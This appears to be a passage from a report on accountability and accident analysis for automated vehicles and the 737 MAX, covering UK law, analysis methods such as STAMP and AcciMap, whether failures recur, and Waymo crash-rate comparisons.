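| Licensed operator, for journeys on which nobody in the car has to be ready to drive | Overseeing the journey and dealing with problems along the way |
| User-in-charge, a person in the car who could take over | Insurance, the car's condition, and the driving after taking over or after the time allowed for doing so runs out |

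While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company or suspend its authorisation. The act also makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold safety information, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is badly hurt as a result. A named manager can be liable as well as the company. Parliament seems to have intended these offences for conduct much like Cruise's in October 2023.

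The act clearly assigns responsibility for the driving to the party that controls the software. Its weak point is the handover. The user-in-charge becomes responsible again when the time allowed for taking over runs out, and simulator studies have not found a single length of time that suits everybody. If the time is too short, the act will hold users responsible for accidents they had little chance to prevent.

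The act also leaves out the cars involved in most of the crashes so far. Drivers using partial automation, such as Autopilot or BlueCruise, remain fully responsible under British law, as do safety operators in prototypes. The act would therefore not have helped Vasquez.

Most of the scheme is not yet operating. The act became law in May 2024, but the government cannot authorise any cars until detailed regulations are in place. The government planned to permit small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

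### Punishment and reporting

Burton and colleagues argue that the threat of lawsuits deters harmful conduct, especially by organisations. However, people who fear punishment may hide their mistakes, so investigators may learn less from each accident.

These cases don't settle whether prosecuting a company leads it to reform. Uber reformed its testing without being prosecuted, although losing the right to test was a kind of penalty. Boeing faced a criminal charge and promised to reform in an agreement with prosecutors, but a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 three years later, two days before the agreement was due to expire.

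How well the threat of prosecution works on individuals depends largely on whether they chose the behaviour. It might persuade a safety operator to put her phone away, but it can't make her more vigilant in the third hour of an uneventful drive. It also gives her a reason not to tell her employer that she keeps losing concentration, which the employer needs to know. US aviation has a workable compromise. The FAA generally waives penalties for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA, but the protection does not cover crimes or deliberate violations. For similar reasons, the British act creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame.

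Companies, by contrast, can calculate whether hiding a fault is cheaper than admitting it. Suppose a company that admits a fault must ground its fleet for three weeks, at a cost of $20 million, and one that is caught hiding it faces the same grounding plus a $2 million fine. Hiding the fault is then cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 91%. If the fine is $40 million, admitting the fault is cheaper once the chance of discovery passes 33%. Cruise's fines were at the low end of that range, but concealment was ruinous because the company lost its permits. A company with a better chance of keeping its permits might reasonably have taken the risk.

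## How the failures combine, and how well recurrence is established

Uber and Boeing both assumed that a person would notice the machine's mistake and correct it in time, and Ford relied on much the same assumption. In each case, engineers, managers and regulators let it pass, and nobody tested it adequately until people had died. An Arizona court convicted Uber's safety operator and a Texas jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot, but neither prosecution had to examine the assumption.

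### How an assumption passes from one layer to the next

The chain is best documented for the 737 MAX:

1. FAA guidance said that pilots would respond to a fault within three seconds. Boeing relied on this figure when it graded an unwanted MCAS activation as "major".
2. That grade let Boeing skip the analysis that, in the Indonesian investigators' view, would have exposed the single sensor.
3. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and it was unlikely to question a figure from its own guidance.
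4. Pilots then had to recognise, within seconds, a fault in software that most of them had never heard of.
5. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA relied on pilots again, and the prescribed procedure did not save the Ethiopian crew.

In Tempe, Uber assumed that its operator would watch the road, and Arizona treated a person behind the wheel as a sufficient safeguard. In the Ford crashes, the company relied on drivers to see stopped vehicles that the car might miss, and federal standards set no requirement for how closely the car had to check that drivers were looking. These two cases fit the pattern less well, because the operator could have put her phone away and the driver in Philadelphia could have stayed off the road after drinking.

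The cases don't show that blaming the person at the controls preserves the assumption or prevents reform, though blame may take pressure off a company or a regulator. Some of the evidence is consistent with such an effect, since other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had twenty months after the Tempe crash. But Uber itself put a second operator back in its cars long before prosecutors charged the operator in the crash, and the Indonesian report on Lion Air listed the crew's handling as only one of nine factors.

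The Cruise collision does not follow this chain, because no one was at the controls. The untested assumption in that case was that the car would correctly identify which side of it had been hit.

### Four cases against the eight categories

The next table checks the four cases for the eight systemic failures the York team describes. "Found" means investigators identified the failing in their own words. "Inferred" means the facts are on record, but calling them this kind of failure takes a further judgement. "No" means the category does not fit or nothing on record supports it.

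| Systemic failure | 737 MAX | Tempe | Ford | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate deployment decision | Found: a design that relied on one sensor entered service | Inferred: tests ran without backup braking or a second operator | Inferred: hands-free driving at speeds where the car could miss a stopped vehicle | Inferred: the fleet ran for three weeks after the dragging |
| Inadequate regulatory control | Found: the FAA misunderstood MCAS when it certified the aircraft | Found: Arizona's oversight was insufficient | Inferred: no federal standard for driver monitoring | No: regulators lacked the facts |
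| Accountability mismatch | No: Boeing admitted responsibility and paid | Inferred: prosecutors did not charge Uber, but a court convicted the operator | No: nothing on record supports it | No: Cruise paid fines and lost its permits |
| Inequitable risk distribution | No: nothing on record supports it | Inferred: a pedestrian bore the risk of a test she had not joined | Inferred: all three people who died were outside the Fords | Inferred: the injured woman was not a passenger |
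| Unanticipated risks | Inferred: Boeing judged repeated activations no worse than one | No: Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers | No: Ford chose the limits on its braking deliberately | Found: the software did not allow for a pedestrian thrown into its lane |
| Model mismatch | Found: the software responded to a stall that was not happening | Found: the software never recognised a pedestrian | Found: the software rated a distracted driver as attentive | Found: the software placed the woman beside the car |
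| Authority mismatch | Inferred: the Ethiopian pilots could not turn the trim wheel | No: the brake worked | No: the brakes worked | No: nobody was at the controls |
| Decision mismatch | Inferred: nose-down trim suited the false reading | Inferred: a delay before braking suited a false alarm | Inferred: ignoring stationary objects avoids needless braking | Inferred: pulling over suited a side impact |

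Of the 32 possible entries, 8 are investigators' findings, 14 are inferred and 10 do not fit. Another analyst could reasonably classify several of them differently. McDermid and colleagues, for example, use the 737 MAX twice to illustrate inadequate regulatory control, once for the original approval and once for the separate decision, made on very different evidence, to let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash.

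Model mismatch is the only failure that investigators found in all four cases, but the category is so broad that it would fit almost any crash in which an automated vehicle misjudged its surroundings. A narrower, more informative pattern is that each machine held data that contradicted its decision and did not use it. The 737 MAX had a second sensor, Uber's car had recorded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions, and a side camera on the Cruise car showed the woman's legs. The Ford in San Antonio tracked its driver's repeated looks at the navigation screen, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the count.

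The Ford and Cruise columns are the fairer test of the framework, because both sets of crashes happened after it was published in 2021. In those crashes, investigators found only model mismatch and, for Cruise, an unanticipated risk.

The table also leaves out some of the firmest findings. The NTSB named Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors, but none of the eight categories covers a company that supervises staff badly. The table also has no row for Cruise's failure to tell regulators about the dragging.

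### Why dependent safeguards fail together

Suppose three safeguards stand between a software error and a crash: the manufacturer's safety analysis, the regulator's review and the person at the controls. Each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

Now add a 5% chance that a shared cause defeats all three at once. The safeguards then fail together whenever the shared cause is present, and once in 1,000 times when it is absent:

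0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

Joint failure is now about 51 times as likely. Improving the individual safeguards hardly helps. If each failed only one time in twenty, the chance of joint failure would still be about 5.0%. Halving the chance of the shared cause would cut it to about 2.6%.

The three-second figure was a shared cause of this kind. Boeing used it in its analysis, the FAA had published it, and the design relied on pilots to meet it, so the three safeguards amounted to little more than one. In the 2014 air traffic control outage, the shared cause was purely technical, as the backup computer replayed the same inputs and failed in the same way. Engineers call these *common-cause failures*. McDermid and colleagues compare their framework's exacerbating factors to them but do not estimate any likelihoods.

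The 5% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for any of these companies. Still, the calculation shows why counting safeguards is a poor way to judge safety. A regulator learns more by asking which single mistake would make several of them fail.

### Swiss cheese, AcciMap and STAMP

Accident researchers' best-known model of how failures combine is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each slice is a layer of defence, the holes are its weaknesses, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people at the controls, and others are weaknesses that designers and managers left behind years earlier. Because the model shows the layers as separate slices, it is easy to forget that one wrong assumption can put a hole in all of them.

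Jens Rasmussen devised AcciMap, and his layered model inspired the York team's. In an AcciMap, an analyst places decisions and events on levels that run from government down to equipment, and draws arrows from each factor to the ones it influenced. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes a standard form with six levels and a ten-step procedure. In one step, the analyst lists every person and organisation involved before looking for what each contributed.

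Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, or STAMP, treats safety as a matter of control rather than of reliable parts, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains. The analyst draws a single diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back, covering regulators, managers, operators and software. In this model, an accident means that some control was missing or did not work.

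STAMP includes CAST, a procedure for use after an accident, and STPA, a procedure for use beforehand. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that a company with an existing STPA could start a CAST investigation quickly, because both use the same diagram. The paper also lists the 737 MAX among the cases analysts have already studied with CAST.

STPA has four steps, which the invented airport shuttle can illustrate:

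1. Decide which losses to prevent. Here, the bus must not hit anyone.
2. Draw the control structure. The attendant can order the bus to stop, and the supplier's engineer can change how the software treats that order.
3. Ask when each order, or its absence, would be dangerous. It would be dangerous if the bus did not stop when someone stepped in front of it.
4. Ask how that could happen. The attendant might not see the person, or the software might ignore her button above 20 km/h.

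Checking the parts individually could miss the last problem, because the button and the software both work as specified. STPA requires an analyst to trace the command from the attendant's hand to the brakes.

The method can still miss whatever the analyst leaves out of the diagram. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that an analysis is valid only within the scope it sets, and that people are more likely to mistake a more detailed analysis for proof of safety. An analyst could have included the pilots in a diagram of the 737 MAX and still assumed that they would respond in three seconds.

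### Applying several methods to the Tempe crash

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to the Tempe crash to find one that a proposed British road-collision investigation body could use. In their AcciMap, they identified 19 people and organisations that could have influenced what happened, and 39 decisions, actions and events that led up to the collision. From these they derived 21 possible recommendations, including international standards for testing, a second operator in each car and a fence at the point where Herzberg crossed.

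They preferred AcciMap, partly because it met six of Rasmussen's seven principles of accident causation. As they acknowledge, this is not surprising, since Rasmussen also devised AcciMap. They rated the methods' practicality themselves and found little evidence on the reliability or validity of most of them.

The study also relied on a short preliminary report and news coverage, before the NTSB had finished its investigation. As a result, it attributes Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking to false alarms that made the ride erratic. Uber and Volvo later told investigators that the reasons were radar interference and conflicting brake commands. The study also reports that the automation had identified the pedestrian on its third attempt, but the NTSB found that it never classified her as a pedestrian. These errors show that an AcciMap can be detailed and convincing even when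 some of its facts are wrong.

The York team and Ryan et al. analysed the same crash with other methods, and both relied heavily on the NTSB's final report. If all three analyses mention poor supervision, their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the analysts did not gather their evidence independently.

### Do analysts agree?

Researchers have tested how far different analysts agree when they use the older methods, with mediocre results.

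*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) compared AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and a newer method, AcciNet. Thirty expert analysts carried out 180 hours of analyses, which yielded 360 comparisons. All three methods produced only weak to moderate positive correlations. Different analysts agreed significantly more when they used STAMP-CAST, but no method made individual analysts noticeably more consistent with their own earlier work.

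*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four published studies of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. The overlap between analysts was 65% with STAMP and 38% with AcciMap, and the overlap in causal factors between the two methods was as low as 8%. In an earlier conference paper, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) found that each study's recommendations reflected what its analyst knew and focused on.

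When two analysts disagree about the causes of an accident, each may have found a real problem that the other missed, so a safety engineer looking for improvements may benefit from both analyses. Low agreement matters much more when counting how often a failure recurs. If one analyst's list of causes shares 38% of its entries with another's, a claim that some failure appears in most accidents may depend on who drew up the lists. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues also tested validity in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* and concluded that the methods need more research before people can use them with confidence.

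### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with two properties will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. The first property is *complex interactions*, which means that small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators cannot quickly understand. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that one event follows another too fast for anyone to stop the sequence.

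Perrow doubted that better management or more safeguards would solve the problem. Each safeguard adds another part that can interact with the rest. The two properties also call for opposite kinds of organisation, since fast sequences require strict procedures set from above, while puzzling ones require people on the spot to improvise.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied by studying what they called *high-reliability organisations*, which ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. These included aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, the usual hierarchy runs routine work, but in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, regardless of rank. This suggested that one organisation could be both strict and flexible. McDermid and colleagues include the principles of such organisations, such as a preoccupation with failure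 and a reluctance to simplify, in their framework as a design-time control.

Neither side is easy to refute. A carrier that has operated safely for ten years supports the Berkeley group, but Perrow could answer that its accident has not happened yet. The Berkeley group had also chosen to study organisations with good records, which made it hard to show that the practices it observed had produced those records.

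The four crashes do little to settle whether such accidents are unavoidable. The MAX and Tempe crashes are poor examples. A standard analysis would have exposed the MAX's reliance on a single sensor, and the Volvo in Tempe already had braking that would probably have prevented the collision or made it less severe. The Cruise crash comes closer, because an obscured lidar view, a wrong map and a sensible rule about pulling over combined within two seconds of the first impact. Cruise fixed that problem within weeks, but this doesn't refute Perrow, who claimed that another combination would follow, not that any single accident was impossible to prevent.

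During the 2014 air traffic control outage, controllers loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft on the ground, which gave them time to deal with a fault that nobody understood yet. Designers of automated vehicles can sometimes do the same by lowering speeds, which gives software and people more time to notice a mistake.

### Do the same failures recur?

Engineering X's comparison of twelve disasters appears to show very strong recurrence. It rates events such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery against ten themes, including leadership, safety culture and oversight. Of the 120 entries, 103 record a significant precursor and another 12 record a factor that investigators mentioned or strongly implied. The other five, which all concern contractors, mark the theme as not applicable.

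That result is suspiciously strong, since no entry records a theme that applied and that the organisation had handled well. The researchers chose the disasters partly because the investigations had identified and considered organisational failings, so they were bound to find many. They also derived the themes from the same twelve events. The comparison serves its purpose of listing things a company should check, but it can't show how often these weaknesses lead to disaster.

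Analysis methods can produce recurrence in the same way. In *The big picture on accident causation*, Salmon, Hulme and colleagues pooled 23 published AcciMap analyses to see how consistent the contributing factors are across industries. Analysts using AcciMap look for causes at every level from equipment to government. If most of the 23 analyses include a failing by government, this may be because governments often contribute to accidents or because the method requires analysts to look for government failings.

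Hindsight further weakens the evidence that these failures recur. After a crash, an unanswered email or a missing safety manager looks like a warning, but investigators seldom check for the same problems at companies that have not had a crash.

The most serious gap is the lack of comparison with organisations that had the same weaknesses and no accident. Suppose 100 companies test automated cars, and 80 of them have no safety department. Ten companies have a serious crash, and eight of those ten have no safety department. The crash rate is 10% with or without a safety department, so in this example its absence made no difference to the risk. An investigator who studied only the crashes would find that 80% of the companies involved had no safety department, and could wrongly blame its absence. Luu's remark that much of Cruise's behaviour is normal at technology companies raises this possibility.

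Aviation has come closer to the right comparison, because observers regularly ride in cockpits on ordinary flights. In 2013 a working group of regulators, airlines and manufacturers published *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a review for the FAA. It drew on 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 pilot reports and observations from more than 9,000 flights. It found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene, but also that they frequently deal with risks before anything goes wrong, which accident reports alone would not show.

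For road vehicles, the best evidence of recurrence concerns specific mechanisms. NHTSA counted 211 crashes in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. The Tesla crashes at Williston and Delray Beach were nearly identical. The NTSB warned after the first that drivers could use such systems on unsuitable roads, so the warning did not depend on hindsight about the second. In aviation, the two 737 MAX crashes began with the same false signal to the same software.

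The evidence that the York team's broader categories recur is much weaker. It would be more convincing if analysts used the categories to predict which companies would have trouble, then compared those predictions with what happened.

### What crash rates add

Crash statistics avoid some of these problems because they include the miles on which nothing happened. In the latest independent study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways.

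Until NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact between a driverless car and another object, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Across all companies, including tests with a driver on board, they judged that 159 of 736 crashes were or might be reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles.

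| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure means little because it is based on two crashes. The overall result is more reliable. Waymo's rate is still about 67% lower than the human rate after weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city, which accounts for differences in where the two drove. Waymo's cars drove into the back of another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers.

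Studies that use other data also find a safety advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among drivers in general. This makes it hard to dismiss the advantage as a product of one method, although the mileage figures come from Waymo itself.

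The advantage is less certain for injuries and deaths. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside who could be hurt. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but this is weak evidence of an advantage over 50 million miles. Human drivers in the study were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so a fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of having none over that distance. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have between four and five fatal crashes, so studies of the newer data should be more informative.

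Another kind of study compares the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled 2,450 incidents from all companies that report to NHTSA and compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, between 19% and 56% of the human share, depending on how Jang defined a reportable crash. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path also made up a smaller share. This method needs no mileage data, so it can cover companies that publish none, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

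Older reviews report more mixed results. Jang cites a comparison of 2,100 accidents involving automated or partly automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers. Accidents were less likely with automation in most matched conditions, but 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and about twice as frequent during turns. The automated group included both driverless cars and cars with a driver, so the results don't apply directly to a driverless fleet.

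Jang also found a weakness in the reports, in which companies describe their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the descriptions. The model may have made mistakes, but Jang attributes the difference to how operators frame events. Cruise's first two reports on the San Francisco collision, which left out the dragging, are an extreme example of the same problem.

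A fleet can therefore have fewer crashes than human drivers on average and still have a serious flaw that only rare situations expose, so a low crash rate doesn't refute an investigation that finds such a flaw, or the reverse. The rate doesn't explain why a particular car dragged a woman along a street. An investigation can, but it doesn't show how often to expect something similar.

Some flaws do not show up in crash rates. Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 23 times without a collision. Nobody outside Cruise can compare its crash rate with Waymo's, because Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate it. Teoh and colleagues, who counted 41 reportable crashes of Cruise's driverless cars, want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location.
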